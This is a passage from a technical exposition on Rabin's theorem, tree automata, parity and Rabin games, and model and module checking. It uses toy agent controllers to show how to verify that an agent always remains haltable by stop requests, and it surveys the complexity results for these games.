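- **Atoms.** Each basic formula gets a small automaton of its own. For "$X$ contains only one node and $Y$ contains only its child on input 0", three states are enough. The automaton starts in "search" and passes this state to one child at a time until it reaches the node in $X$. There it sends "expect" to child 0, which must be the node in $Y$. All other nodes are in state "done" and must belong to neither set. The acceptance condition requires "done" infinitely often on every path, so the search cannot go on forever.
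- **Or.** For "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", put the two automata side by side and allow a run to begin in either start state. If one formula mentions a set that the other does not, the other's automaton ignores that bit.
- **There is a set.** For $\exists X\,\varphi$, delete the bit for $X$ from the labels of all transitions and leave the states unchanged. This step is called projection. A transition that required a 1 or a 0 in that position now applies in both cases, so the choice of transitions in a run amounts to a choice of $X$.
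- **Not.** For $\neg\varphi$, build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that the automaton for $\varphi$ rejects. This step is called complementation.

The remaining connectives follow from these. For example, $\forall X\,\varphi$ means the same as $\neg\exists X\,\neg\varphi$, so it costs two complementations and a projection.

The halt property begins with $\forall x\,\exists y$, which we can rewrite as $\neg\exists x\,\neg\exists y$. Working outwards, the procedure first produces an automaton for "there is a halt node at or below $x$". After one complementation and the projection of $x$, it has an automaton for "some node has no halt node at or below it". Simplified by hand, this automaton has three states, with "seek" as the start state:

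| State | On "act" | On "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| seek | (seek, free), (free, seek) or (barren, barren) | (seek, free) or (free, seek) |
| barren | (barren, barren) | no transition |
| free | (free, free) | (free, free) |

This automaton, N, moves down one path in state "seek" until it chooses a node from which the agent will never halt. From there on, state "barren" checks that every label is "act". The only Rabin pair is ({seek}, {barren, free}), so the search must eventually end. N accepts B's tree by switching to "barren" below node 1, and rejects G's tree because every subtree contains a halt node. Complementing once more should turn N into an automaton for AG EF halt.

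Rabin also proved the converse, that every tree automaton has an equivalent formula. The formula is true when there are sets of nodes that encode a run in which every path meets the acceptance condition. For the two-state automaton, this means there is a set $P$ such that every "act" node has exactly one child in $P$, no "halt" node has a child in $P$, and no path eventually stays in $P$ forever. It follows that every MSO formula, however many times its set quantifiers alternate, has an equivalent with one block of "there are sets" followed by a single "for every set".

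### Why negation is hard

An automaton accepts a tree if some run is good on all paths, and rejects it if every run is bad on some path. To complement the automaton, we have to restate the rejection condition as "some run is good on all paths" for a new automaton.

Reversing the acceptance condition is not enough. A run of the two-state automaton would then be accepting if c occurred only finitely often on every path. But in any run, each node has at least one child in state c, so some path contains c infinitely often. The reversed automaton would therefore accept no tree, although it should accept B's. McNaughton's method for sequences, which first makes the automaton deterministic, also fails here because no deterministic tree automaton recognizes AG EF halt.

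Rabin worked directly with the condition that every run has a bad path, which he described with pairs of sets. He removed the pairs one at a time until the condition was simple enough for an ordinary automaton. Each removal divides the problem into many smaller ones that start at different nodes, and the new automaton has to run a copy of an old one for each. The number of copies could grow without limit along a path, so Rabin merged copies that reach a node in the same state, which keeps the number at every node bounded. He used induction over countable ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, to show that the chain of smaller problems always ends.

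Gurevich and Harrington called this proof "cumbersome" and replaced it with one based on a game between two players, Automaton and Pathfinder. The game starts at the root of a given tree, in the start state. In each round, Automaton picks a transition that fits the current state and label, and Pathfinder picks one of the two children. Play moves to that child, in the state the transition assigns it. Automaton wins if the resulting path meets the acceptance condition, and loses if no transition applies.

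The automaton accepts a tree exactly when Automaton has a winning strategy in the game on that tree. If there is an accepting run, Automaton can win by picking that run's transitions. Conversely, a winning strategy provides a transition for every node that Pathfinder could reach, and these transitions form an accepting run.

To complement the automaton, we need to know that Pathfinder has a winning strategy whenever Automaton does not. A game with this property is called determined. We have to prove that this game is determined, because the axiom of choice implies that some infinite games are not. The proof must also show that Pathfinder can win with little memory, because the new automaton will read Pathfinder's strategy from labels on the tree. Each label can hold only a fixed amount of information, whereas the history of a play grows with every round.

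Gurevich and Harrington showed that a bounded summary of the history is enough. Their "later appearance record" lists the states visited so far in order of their latest visit. For example, after the states c, p, p, c, the record is "p, c". With two states there are five possible records, counting the empty one. One of the players always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current node and this record, a result they called forgetful determinacy. Büchi had reduced complementation to a statement of this kind in 1977 and proved that statement in a 1981 manuscript, but his proof used another complicated induction on ordinals.

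In 1991, E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Andrzej Mostowski, showed that in every parity game one of the players has a positional winning strategy, meaning one that depends only on the current position and not on any record of earlier moves. In the game on a tree, Pathfinder's position consists of the current node and the transition that Automaton has just picked.

### Complementing an automaton, step by step

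*How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?* (Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski, 2018) sets out a modern construction that uses positional strategies. It works for N, whose parity acceptance condition assigns 1 to "seek" and 0 to the other two states.

1. **Write Pathfinder's strategy on the tree.** At each node, a positional strategy is a finite table that gives a direction for every transition. Finkbeiner (2011), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, calls it a local strategy. N has eight transitions, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such tables, but few of them are useful. Pathfinder must always follow the child in state "seek", since Automaton wins any play that enters "free". The only real decision is where to go after (barren, barren), and an arrow from each "act" node to one of its children can record it.
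2. **Work out when the strategy wins.** Automaton can stay in "seek" for any number of rounds and then switch to "barren" at any "act" node. From there Pathfinder follows the arrows, and Automaton loses if the play reaches a halt node, where "barren" has no transition. If Automaton never switches, "seek" occurs forever and Automaton also loses. So the arrows form a winning strategy exactly if no path, from some point on, follows arrows through "act" nodes forever.
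3. **Check this condition on one path with a deterministic automaton.** Two states are enough: p if the path has just followed an arrow from an "act" node, and c otherwise. The path passes the check if c occurs infinitely often.
4. **Run this automaton on all paths at once and delete the arrows.** At an "act" node, the child at the end of the arrow gets p and the other gets c. At a "halt" node, both children get c. Once projection has removed the arrows from the labels, a run may place each arrow freely, so an "act" node allows both (p, c) and (c, p).

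The result is the two-state automaton for AG EF halt. Its pending promise is Pathfinder's route to a halt node. The proof of completeness gave Pathfinder a winning strategy by sending p towards the nearest halt node.

For larger automata, step 3 is the most laborious. Automaton may pick different transitions along the same path, so many plays can follow that path, and Pathfinder's strategy must win them all. It is easy to build a nondeterministic automaton that accepts a path if Automaton wins some play along it. McNaughton's theorem, or a later construction by Shmuel Safra, makes this automaton deterministic. Its acceptance condition can then be reversed, so that it accepts a path only if Pathfinder wins every play along it.

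Step 4 needs a deterministic automaton. Two paths share every node until they separate, and a run can assign only one state to each shared node. A nondeterministic automaton might need different states there, depending on how each path continues. Tree automata therefore can't be made deterministic in general, but the proof still depends on determinism for automata on single paths.

### Emptiness and regular trees

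Once we can complement automata, we can turn every MSO formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the trees satisfying the formula. To decide whether any tree satisfies it, we check whether the automaton accepts any tree, which is the emptiness problem. For Büchi automata on sequences, *Three Lectures on Automatic Structures* (Khoussainov and Minnes, 2008) describes a simple test that searches the transition diagram for a "lasso", a path from the start state to an accepting state followed by a loop back to that accepting state.

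For trees, the test is again a game, but no tree is given. The positions are the automaton's states. In each round, one player, the builder, picks a transition from the current state, including its label, and the opponent picks one of the two children. The builder wins if the sequence of states meets the acceptance condition. The automaton accepts some tree exactly when the builder can win from the start state.

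This game has finitely many positions, so the builder has finitely many positional strategies. In a parity game the builder needs only a positional strategy, so an algorithm could try them all. The same holds if the acceptance condition consists of Rabin pairs. *Progress measures, immediate determinacy, and a subset construction for tree automata* proves that the player with the Rabin condition has a positional strategy in certain infinite games based on tree automata, whereas forgetful determinacy relies on more information about the past.

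As an example, we can also require, in addition to AG EF halt, that the agent begin by acting and, while acting, halt only in response to a stop request. The automaton then needs four states, c, p, c\* and p\*. The starred states mean the same as the unstarred ones but apply only to nodes labeled "act". The start state is c\*. At an "act" node, the child on input 0 always gets a starred state, because no request has arrived there. At a "halt" node, both children get c.

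| State | On "act" | On "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| c\* and p\* | (p\*, c) or (c\*, p) | no transition |
| c and p | (p\*, c) or (c\*, p) | (c, c) |

The builder has $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 36$ positional strategies. Any strategy that picks (p\*, c) in both starred states loses, because the opponent can choose input 0 forever and keep the play in p\*. Such a strategy sends the promise down the branch without requests, where the agent may not halt. The builder wins by picking (c\*, p) in state c\* and "halt" in states c and p. The choice in p\* does not matter, since the play never gets there.

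A positional strategy gives each state one label, and one next state for each input, which is the transition table of a Moore machine. The winning strategy above describes a controller that acts until the first stop request and then halts for good. Unlike G, it obeys a request at the first step. Building a controller from a specification is called synthesis.

The same reasoning proves that if a tree automaton accepts at least one tree, it accepts a regular one. This is Rabin's basis theorem. For a parity automaton with $n$ states, the regular tree obtained this way has at most $n$ different subtrees, because under a positional strategy the subtree below a node depends only on the state at that node.

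Bartholdi and Salo sketch a proof of the theorem without games, by cutting up an accepting run and reassembling it. They call a state other than the start state live if a run can still leave it, and argue by induction on the number of live states. In the main case, every live state keeps reappearing however far down the run one goes, so some path visits all of them infinitely often. That path satisfies some pair $(L, U)$, so $L$ contains no live states. They choose a state $q$ from $U$ that recurs on the path. By induction, one regular piece of a run leads from the root to occurrences of $q$, and another leads from $q$ to further occurrences of $q$. Attaching a copy of the second piece at every occurrence gives a regular run. Any path that meets $q$ infinitely often satisfies the pair, because it keeps visiting $U$ and cannot enter $L$, which it could never leave to return to $q$.

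*Compatibility of Shelah and Stupp's and Muchnik's Iteration…* (Kuske, 2008) states the theorem in logical terms. A set of nodes is regular if an ordinary finite automaton accepts exactly the input histories in it. If an MSO formula is true of some regular sets, it remains true of them when its set quantifiers range only over regular sets.

This means that if any controller satisfies an MSO specification, some finite-state controller does too, so a designer never needs unbounded memory to meet one. The controller that counts stop requests has no finite table, but each MSO property of its tree also holds for some finite-state controller. The theorem does not provide a single finite-state controller that shares all of these properties, and it does not help to check the original controller.

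Rabin's procedure decides whether an S2S sentence is true by writing it as $\exists X\,\varphi$, building the automaton for $\varphi$ and testing whether it accepts any tree. For the sentence that contains G's transition table and the halt property, the automaton accepts exactly one tree, whose labels record G's state at each node. For the corresponding sentence about B, the automaton accepts no tree. If the controller is given, a game on its states gives the same verdict more directly.

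### The axioms behind the theorem

Rabin's theorem requires more set theory to prove than most decidability results. Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski measured how much using reverse mathematics, the study of the weakest axioms sufficient to prove a given theorem. They worked in second-order arithmetic, a theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Its main axioms, the comprehension axioms, state that certain formulas define sets. The more alternating set quantifiers these formulas may contain, the stronger the axioms.

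Most theorems studied in this way need only formulas without set quantifiers. The complementation theorem for tree automata is provable from $\Pi^1_3$-comprehension, an axiom scheme that allows formulas with three alternating blocks of set quantifiers. Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski showed that it is not provable from the slightly weaker $\Delta^1_3$-comprehension, which covers only properties definable both by such a formula beginning with "for all sets" and by one beginning with "there is a set". The same bounds hold for the decidability of S2S.

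They also proved that complementation, the decidability of S2S and the positional determinacy of all parity games are equivalent, assuming comprehension for formulas with two alternating blocks of set quantifiers. Proving any of the three therefore takes axioms of the same strength. These axioms are all far weaker than standard set theory, so the result gives no reason to doubt Rabin's theorem.

The strong axioms are necessary because the games in the complementation proof are played on infinite trees. A very weak theory of arithmetic is enough to prove positional determinacy for parity games with finitely many positions, including the game in the emptiness test.

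## Checking one controller as a game

The emptiness test determines whether any controller could satisfy a specification, but an engineer who has already built a controller needs to know whether that particular one does. AG EF halt is satisfiable, because a controller that halts immediately has the property, and its negation is also satisfiable, because B lacks the property. Running Rabin's algorithm on the formula alone therefore cannot determine whether G or B satisfies it. It could do so only for a formula that is true of every tree or of none.

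### Satisfiability and model checking

Rabin's theorem settles satisfiability, whereas verifying an agent is model checking. *Verification*, a survey chapter by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, reduces both problems to standard questions about automata. These are nonemptiness (whether an automaton accepts anything), containment (whether it accepts everything that another automaton accepts) and membership (whether it accepts a given object).

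Model checking a condition on single traces is a containment question, because a controller has many traces and all of them must meet the condition. The usual method, which Vardi and Wilke describe in *Automata*, is to build an automaton for the negated formula, run it side by side with the controller, and check that the combination accepts nothing. For a property of trees, we only need to check membership, which is simpler. A deterministic controller produces exactly one tree, so we check whether the formula's automaton accepts it.

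Checking G through the S2S sentence takes more work, because the sentence includes G's transition table and so turns model checking into a satisfiability problem. The procedure has to build automata for both the table and the property, then search for a tree that the engineer could have written down at the start.

### The acceptance game

We can also use the game between Automaton and Pathfinder, which helped to prove Rabin's theorem, to decide membership. On an infinite tree, the game has infinitely many positions, each consisting of a node and an automaton state. But everything below a node depends only on the controller's state there, so we can replace the node with that state. This leaves finitely many positions, each a pair such as (w, p).

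Each round has three steps:

1. Automaton looks up the controller's output in its current state and picks a transition that applies to this output and the current automaton state.
2. Pathfinder picks an input, 0 or 1.
3. The controller moves to the next state in its table, and the automaton moves to the state that the transition assigns to that child.

The rules for winning are the same as before.

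Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski prove that folding the tree in this way does not change the winner. One player has a positional winning strategy in the finite game, and can win the infinite game by making the same move at each node as at the matching finite position. The proof needs only comprehension for formulas without set quantifiers, which is much weaker than the axioms behind Rabin's theorem.

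The emptiness game differs only in that its builder also chooses the labels. With the two-state automaton for AG EF halt, the builder wins by picking "halt" every time. In the acceptance game, the labels come from the controller, so in B's state l, Automaton has to use a transition for "act".

### Solving the game for G and B

Automaton moves at $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ positions in the game for G and at $4 \cdot 2 = 8$ in the game for B. States c and p have the same transitions, so the available moves depend only on the controller's state. In the table below, Automaton chooses the column and Pathfinder chooses the input, where 0 selects the first entry and 1 selects the second.

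| Controller state | Promise goes to child 0 | Promise goes to child 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s in G | (w, p) or (w, c) | (w, c) or (w, p) |
| s in B | (w, p) or (l, c) | (w, c) or (l, p) |
| w in both | (w, p) or (h, c) | (w, c) or (h, p) |
| l in B | (l, p) or (l, c) | (l, c) or (l, p) |

In state h there is no promise to pass on, and every move leads to (h, c).

Automaton wins if the play visits positions with c infinitely often. To solve the game, we list all positions and find those from which Automaton can force at least one more visit to a listed position with c. We delete the others from the list and repeat the search until nothing changes. Automaton wins from the positions that remain.

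For G, the first pass deletes nothing:

- From h, the next position is (h, c), so Automaton needs one round.
- From w, Automaton sends the promise to child 1. Pathfinder can move to (w, c), which is already a c-position, or to (h, p), from which the play continues to (h, c). Automaton needs at most two rounds.
- From s, every move leads to w, so Automaton needs at most three rounds.

Automaton can therefore force another visit to c after every visit, and G has the property. The list includes (s, p), although no play starting at (s, c) reaches it.

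For B, the first pass deletes (l, c) and (l, p) because Pathfinder can follow the promise to whichever child Automaton gives it, which keeps the play in (l, p). State s stays on the list after this pass because Automaton can send the promise to child 0. If Pathfinder then chooses input 1, the play enters the locked state at (l, c), which counts as a visit to c. In the second pass, (l, c) is no longer on the list, and Pathfinder can move from s to l whatever Automaton does, so (s, c) and (s, p) are deleted. The third pass deletes nothing. Automaton wins from w and h but not from the start position (s, c), so B fails.

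This procedure works for a Büchi condition. Parity and Rabin conditions need more elaborate methods, which also take longer.

For many temporal formulas, we can build the game directly from the formula without first constructing an ordinary tree automaton. For AG EF halt, a position pairs a controller state with either AG EF halt or EF halt. Pathfinder chooses the inputs at first and may at any point claim that the agent can no longer halt. Automaton then chooses the inputs and wins if the controller reaches a halt state. Automaton also wins if Pathfinder never makes the claim. Pathfinder wins the game for B by sending one stop request and making the claim in state l, where Automaton can only keep the controller looping without halting.

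This version uses an alternating automaton, which can send several states to the same child. Translating a branching-time formula into an ordinary tree automaton can make it exponentially larger, which was a long-standing objection to using tree automata in model checking. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, overcame this objection with alternating automata, which grow only in proportion to the formula. Combining such an automaton with a given controller leaves no labels to choose, so the emptiness problem is much simpler than the one that decides satisfiability. A program can also build the combined positions as the search reaches them, so it never has to examine parts of the controller that are irrelevant to the formula.

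### Reading a counterexample

To win against B, Pathfinder chooses input 1 in state s. In state l, it chooses the input whose child has the promise. The play reaches (l, p) within two rounds and stays there forever.

An engineer can use this result without knowing about promises. Without the automaton states, it is just three entries in B's transition table: s leads to l on input 1, and l leads to l on both inputs. Since l outputs "act", a stop request at the first step makes the agent impossible to stop. The engineer can confirm this from the table without trusting the program that solved the game. The counterexample also suggests a repair, which is to make l lead to h on input 1. Then l would behave like w, and B would behave exactly like G.

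A single path would be much less helpful. For example, B acts forever when the operator sends one request at the first step and none afterwards, but so does G, which has the property. Even the path on which the operator sends a request at every step does not prove that B fails, because some other continuation might have halted it. The evidence has to cover everything below node 1, and the two loops at l do so in finite form.

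Model checkers have often lacked this kind of output. In *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking*, Clarke, Jha and colleagues (2002) observed that even advanced tools could produce only fairly simple counterexamples, although engineers consider counterexamples one of the main benefits of model checking. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) found that most tools still returned single paths, and proposed tree-shaped counterexamples with annotated states. In her master's thesis, Sharon Shoham takes annotated counterexamples for CTL directly from the model-checking game, and these contain exactly what is needed to refute the formula.

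Evidence that a property holds can need branches too. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) gives the example of a small board game in which a player can go on forever without winning, while a win always remains possible. The player can do this by repeating a loop of four states from which the winning state is always reachable. The loop alone shows only that the player need not win, so the evidence must also include a route from the loop to the winning state. G has the same pattern because it can stay in w forever on input 0, while input 1 always offers a way to h.

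When a controller passes, Automaton's winning strategy is the evidence. For G, this strategy sends the promise to child 1 in state w, so the operator's procedure is to send a request, and to send another if the agent is still acting. The numbers of rounds in the solution, three for s, two for w and one for h, prove that the procedure ends.

In *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics…*, Kura and Unno (2026) search for similar evidence about programs with infinitely many states. One example program subtracts 1 from a number $x$ until $x$ reaches 0. To prove that the program stops when it starts at 100, a solver looks for a set of values that contains 100 and that no step leaves. It must also find an ordering in which every step goes down and no descent can continue forever. Their method extends this idea to parity games, where a solution guarantees that a positional winning strategy exists.

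### When the environment can withhold inputs

The acceptance game treats both inputs as available at every step. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking* (1996), illustrate why this is a problem with two drink machines. Both repeatedly boil water and then serve tea or coffee, but one makes the choice internally and the other lets the customer choose. They have the same tree of possible executions, and AG EF tea is true of that tree, so an ordinary model checker passes both. But if every customer orders coffee, the second machine will never serve tea.

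Kupferman and Vardi therefore defined a stricter test, called module checking. It divides the states into system states, where the system determines what can happen next, and environment states, where the environment does. The environment may cut off branches after an environment state, as long as it leaves at least one, but it may not cut any after a system state. Each way of cutting the tree represents one possible environment, and the property must hold in every resulting tree. These trees include the uncut one, which represents what *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) calls the maximal environment, which never restricts the next states. A controller that passes module checking therefore also passes ordinary model checking.

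All of G's inputs come from outside, so all three of its states are environment states. If the environment cuts off child 1 at every node, the only nodes left are $\varepsilon$, 0, 00, 000 and so on, all labeled "act". AG EF halt is false in this tree, so G fails module checking although it passed the ordinary check.

The environment cuts branches once, and they stay cut while we evaluate the rest of the formula. When we evaluate EF halt at a node, we therefore can't look for a halt on a branch that was cut. For example, a network fault that blocks every stop request also blocks those an operator would send in an emergency.

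AG $\neg$bad does not have this problem, because cutting branches cannot add a bad node. Kupferman and Vardi prove that the two checks agree for every CTL or CTL\* formula that only expresses requirements on all paths. The checks also agree for LTL. Only formulas that require something to be possible can pass the ordinary check and fail the stricter one. Such a formula and its negation may both fail the stricter check. This happens with G, because AG EF halt is true in the uncut tree and false in the tree without requests.

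Module checking is in general much harder than model checking. For CTL and CTL\* it is as hard as satisfiability. Kupferman and Vardi prove this by attaching an extra branch to each node and letting the environment decide whether to keep a certain continuation of that branch. The node counts as labelled $q$ exactly when the environment keeps the continuation, so the environment can produce every possible labelling. Checking that $\neg\varphi$ holds in all the resulting trees is therefore equivalent to checking that no tree satisfies $\varphi$.

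Properties of the form AG EF halt are an exception, as Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001), in *Module checking*, the journal version of the work, also stress. One can check them state by state. Call a state safe if it meets one of these conditions:

- it is a halt state;
- it is a system state with at least one safe successor;
- it is an environment state and all its successors are safe.

We start with the halt states as the safe set and keep adding states that qualify. The property holds if we eventually add every reachable state. For G, the safe set contains only h. State w would qualify only if both w and h were already in the set, so we never add w, and we never add s either.

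If all states are environment states, this test requires the agent to halt infinitely often on every path, which is the LTL formula GF halt. A controller could satisfy this formula only by halting even when nobody asks it to. G's failure therefore shows that the guarantee depends on the channel that carries the stop requests, not that G needs a redesign.

### What the stop channel must guarantee

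The simplest sufficient assumption is that the environment may cut off child 0 but never child 1, so the operator can always get a stop request through. Under this assumption G passes, because two stop requests in a row halt it from any state. Any other controller passes if and only if repeated stop requests eventually halt it from every reachable state. This condition is necessary because the environment can cut off child 0 from any point on, after which the operator can send only stop requests.

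B still fails because it ignores the requests it receives. It lacks the property even in the uncut tree, and no assumption about the channel can change that.

For G, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the channel is open infinitely often on every path, even if it is sometimes blocked. G enters state w after the first step and stays there until a request arrives, so the operator can halt it the next time the channel is open. The weaker assumption would not be enough for a controller that halts only after two requests in a row, because the channel might be open only at every other step, and then the second request would never arrive in time.

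In practice, a request may pass through a network or other software that can lose it. We can model this by splitting each step into two states. In the first, the operator decides whether to send a request. This is a system state because both options are always open. In the second, which is an environment state, the network delivers or drops the request. If the network may drop every request, G fails as before.

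Now suppose the network never drops more than two requests in a row. We add a counter for consecutive drops to the model. After two drops, the network must deliver the next request, which takes G from w to h. That network state is safe, and so is the operator's state just before it. Working backwards, we find that every reachable state is safe, so G passes the test. The operator needs at most four requests: one that G ignores in state s, two that the network drops, and one that arrives.

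An engineer may know only that the network cannot drop requests forever. The state-by-state test does not take this fairness condition into account. An operator who keeps sending requests will still halt G under this condition, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

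## What the check costs

The games for G and B are small enough to solve by hand. In larger checks, three steps can require a lot of computation: translating the formula into an automaton, solving a game with a Rabin or parity condition, and searching the controller's states.

### Translating the formula

Most steps of the translation from MSO to automata take little computation. For "or", the sizes of the two automata add, and projection leaves the number of states unchanged. Complementation takes much more, because projection leaves an automaton with many possible runs on a tree, and the complement must accept the tree exactly when all of them fail.

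In the construction with Pathfinder's strategies, the growth comes from step 3, which makes an automaton on single paths deterministic. The deterministic automaton has to track the set of states the original could be in, and $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets. It must also store enough about each possible play to determine whether the play meets the acceptance condition. If the parity condition uses $d$ numbers, called priorities, the usual constructions need up to $2^{O(nd \log nd)}$ states.

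The formula $\exists X\,\exists Y\,\varphi$ needs two projections and no complementation between them. But $\forall X\,\exists Y\,\varphi$ means $\neg\exists X\,\neg\exists Y\,\varphi$, so the procedure has to complement after each projection. Each further switch between "for all" and "there is" adds another exponential on top of the previous ones. Even if complementing an automaton with $n$ states gave only $2^n$ states, three complementations would take a five-state automaton to 32 states, then 4.3 billion, then a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

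The time needed to translate an MSO formula into an automaton is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound it, because the height of the tower grows with the formula. In the 1970s Albert Meyer proved that every other method of deciding MSO formulas also takes non-elementary time, even if each element has only one successor and the quantifiers range only over finite sets. Adding a few quantifiers can turn a formula about a distance $m$ into one about a distance of roughly $2^m$. Fairly short formulas can therefore describe enormously long computations, and no algorithm can predict the results of all such computations much faster than running them. Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer later calculated that a circuit able to decide every formula of this kind with up to 610 symbols needs at least $10^{125}$ gates.

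Many useful formulas are far from this worst case. The halt property, for example, needs two complementations, but the resulting automaton has only two states. An engineer also needs to translate each formula only once, because the same automaton works for every controller. For a fixed automaton, the rest of the check takes time polynomial in the number of controller states.

### Rabin games

Emerson and Jutla showed in 1988 that the emptiness test for Rabin tree automata, which asks whether an automaton accepts any tree, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a positional strategy for the builder. Once that strategy is fixed, only the opponent has choices, and a graph search can check whether some path violates every Rabin pair. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would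 give one for every problem in NP and so prove that P = NP.

The number of pairs, $k$, makes the check difficult. The table below gives the running time of successive algorithms for a Rabin game with $n$ positions and $m$ possible moves. The last column shows the running time for $n = 1000$, $m = 2000$ and $k = 10$, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Algorithm | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
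| Emerson and Jutla; Pnueli and Rosner (late 1980s) | $(nk)^{3k}$ | $10^{120}$ |
| Kupferman and Vardi (1998) | $m\,n^{2k}\,k!$ | $7 \times 10^{69}$ |
| Piterman and Pnueli (2006) | $m\,n^{k+1}\,k\,k!$ | $7 \times 10^{43}$ |
| Conversion to a parity game (after 2017) | $m\,n^2\,(k!)^2$ | $3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Majumdar, Sağlam and Thejaswini (2024) | $m\,n\,k!$ | $7 \times 10^{12}$ |

The factor $k!$ is the number of ways to order the $k$ pairs. Converting a Rabin game into a parity game adds such an order to each position, much like the later appearance record of Gurevich and Harrington. The new game has $nk^2k!$ positions, so it also takes exponential memory.

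*Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees* (Majumdar, Sağlam and Thejaswini, 2024) gives an algorithm that avoids building this larger game. The algorithm gives each position a label that measures progress towards winning, as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 measured the distance to a halt in G. The labels are nodes of a tree in which each branch lists pairs in some order. The algorithm raises any label that conflicts with the labels of the next positions, and stops when no conflicts remain. It can work out parts of the tree as needed, so it uses only polynomial memory.

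In *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games* (2023), Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues explain why the orders seem hard to avoid. They start from a scheduling puzzle with $k$ events and a list of clauses, each containing up to four claims of the form "$x$ comes before $y$". The task is to order the events so that at least one claim in every clause is true.

The puzzle becomes a game in which one player repeatedly names a clause and the other answers with a claim from it. Each event gets a Rabin pair, and the claim "$x$ comes before $y$" counts as a good visit for $x$ and a bad one for $y$. If a suitable order exists, the second player can always pick claims that are true in it. The earliest event that keeps coming up has infinitely many good visits and only finitely many bad ones, so the second player wins. If no such order exists, any positional strategy for the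 second player contains a cycle of claims, such as "$x$ before $y$" and "$y$ before $x$". The first player can keep naming the clauses in that cycle, so every event in it has infinitely many bad visits and the first player wins.

Casares and colleagues concluded from this reduction that no algorithm solves Rabin games in time $2^{o(k \log k)} \cdot n^{O(1)}$. Since $k!$ grows like $2^{k \log k}$, the algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues would be close to the best possible. A more complicated proof by Calude and colleagues had already implied the same lower bound.

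### The refuted hypothesis

Both proofs assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on yes/no variables, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables in the worst case.

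OpenAI refuted ETH on 26 October 2026 with an algorithm that takes $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. The proof assistant Lean verified a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, also formalised in Lean.

The lower bound for Rabin games has therefore lost its support, though it could still be true. Lance Fortnow stresses in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. An algorithm much faster than $k!$ is now a realistic research goal, but a polynomial-time one would still prove P = NP, because Rabin games are NP-complete whether or not ETH holds.

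The new algorithm does not by itself make Rabin games faster to solve. One can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, but Fortnow points out that for problems such as the travelling salesman, the translation adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. A direct translation of Rabin games has a similar problem. It has to describe a strategy for all $n$ positions, so the number of variables grows with $n$ even if there are few pairs.

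OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical effect for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries all combinations on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### Parity games

In a parity game, whichever player wins has a positional winning strategy, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. If an NP-complete problem had this property, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. This is one reason they expect parity games to be easier than Rabin games, and *Reproducing parity game algorithms with Oink* (van Dijk, 2024) reports a general belief that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

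In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues proved in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* that an algorithm can solve a game with $n$ positions in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is close to polynomial. For $n = 1000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, whereas $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. If the number of priorities is small compared with $n$, the time is polynomial. A game for AG EF halt has only two priorities, so it could be solved in polynomial time even before this result.

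Later research also covered mean-payoff games, in which every move has a payoff and one player tries to maximize the long-run average. A parity game with $n$ positions and priorities up to $d$ becomes a mean-payoff game if each move from a position with priority $p$ has the payoff $(-1)^p n^{d-p}$. When both players use positional strategies, the play ends in a cycle of at most $n$ positions. The payoffs for the smallest priority on the cycle are large enough to determine the sign of the average, which is positive exactly when that priority is even. A polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time.

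OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of this release, lists a group of them as giving quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Such algorithms already existed for ordinary parity games, so the advance is for harder related games, including those with random moves and those that combine a parity condition with a payoff.

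*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a different quasipolynomial-time method for several of these games. It treats the values of all $d$ positions as a point in $d$-dimensional space. The rules of the game define a function that moves any two points closer together, and the true values are the one point that the function leaves in place. The algorithm starts with a cube that contains this point and shrinks each side by an eighth per round. In each direction, it only has to determine which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards.

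None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, call it a major open question whether mean-payoff games have one, and add in a note that OpenAI's algorithm does not settle it. They also prove that finding the players' optimal strategies is no easier, up to polynomial factors, when the value of every position is known. Oliver Friedmann had proved the same for parity games. In a controller check, the verdict alone may therefore not help much in finding the strategy that serves as evidence for it.

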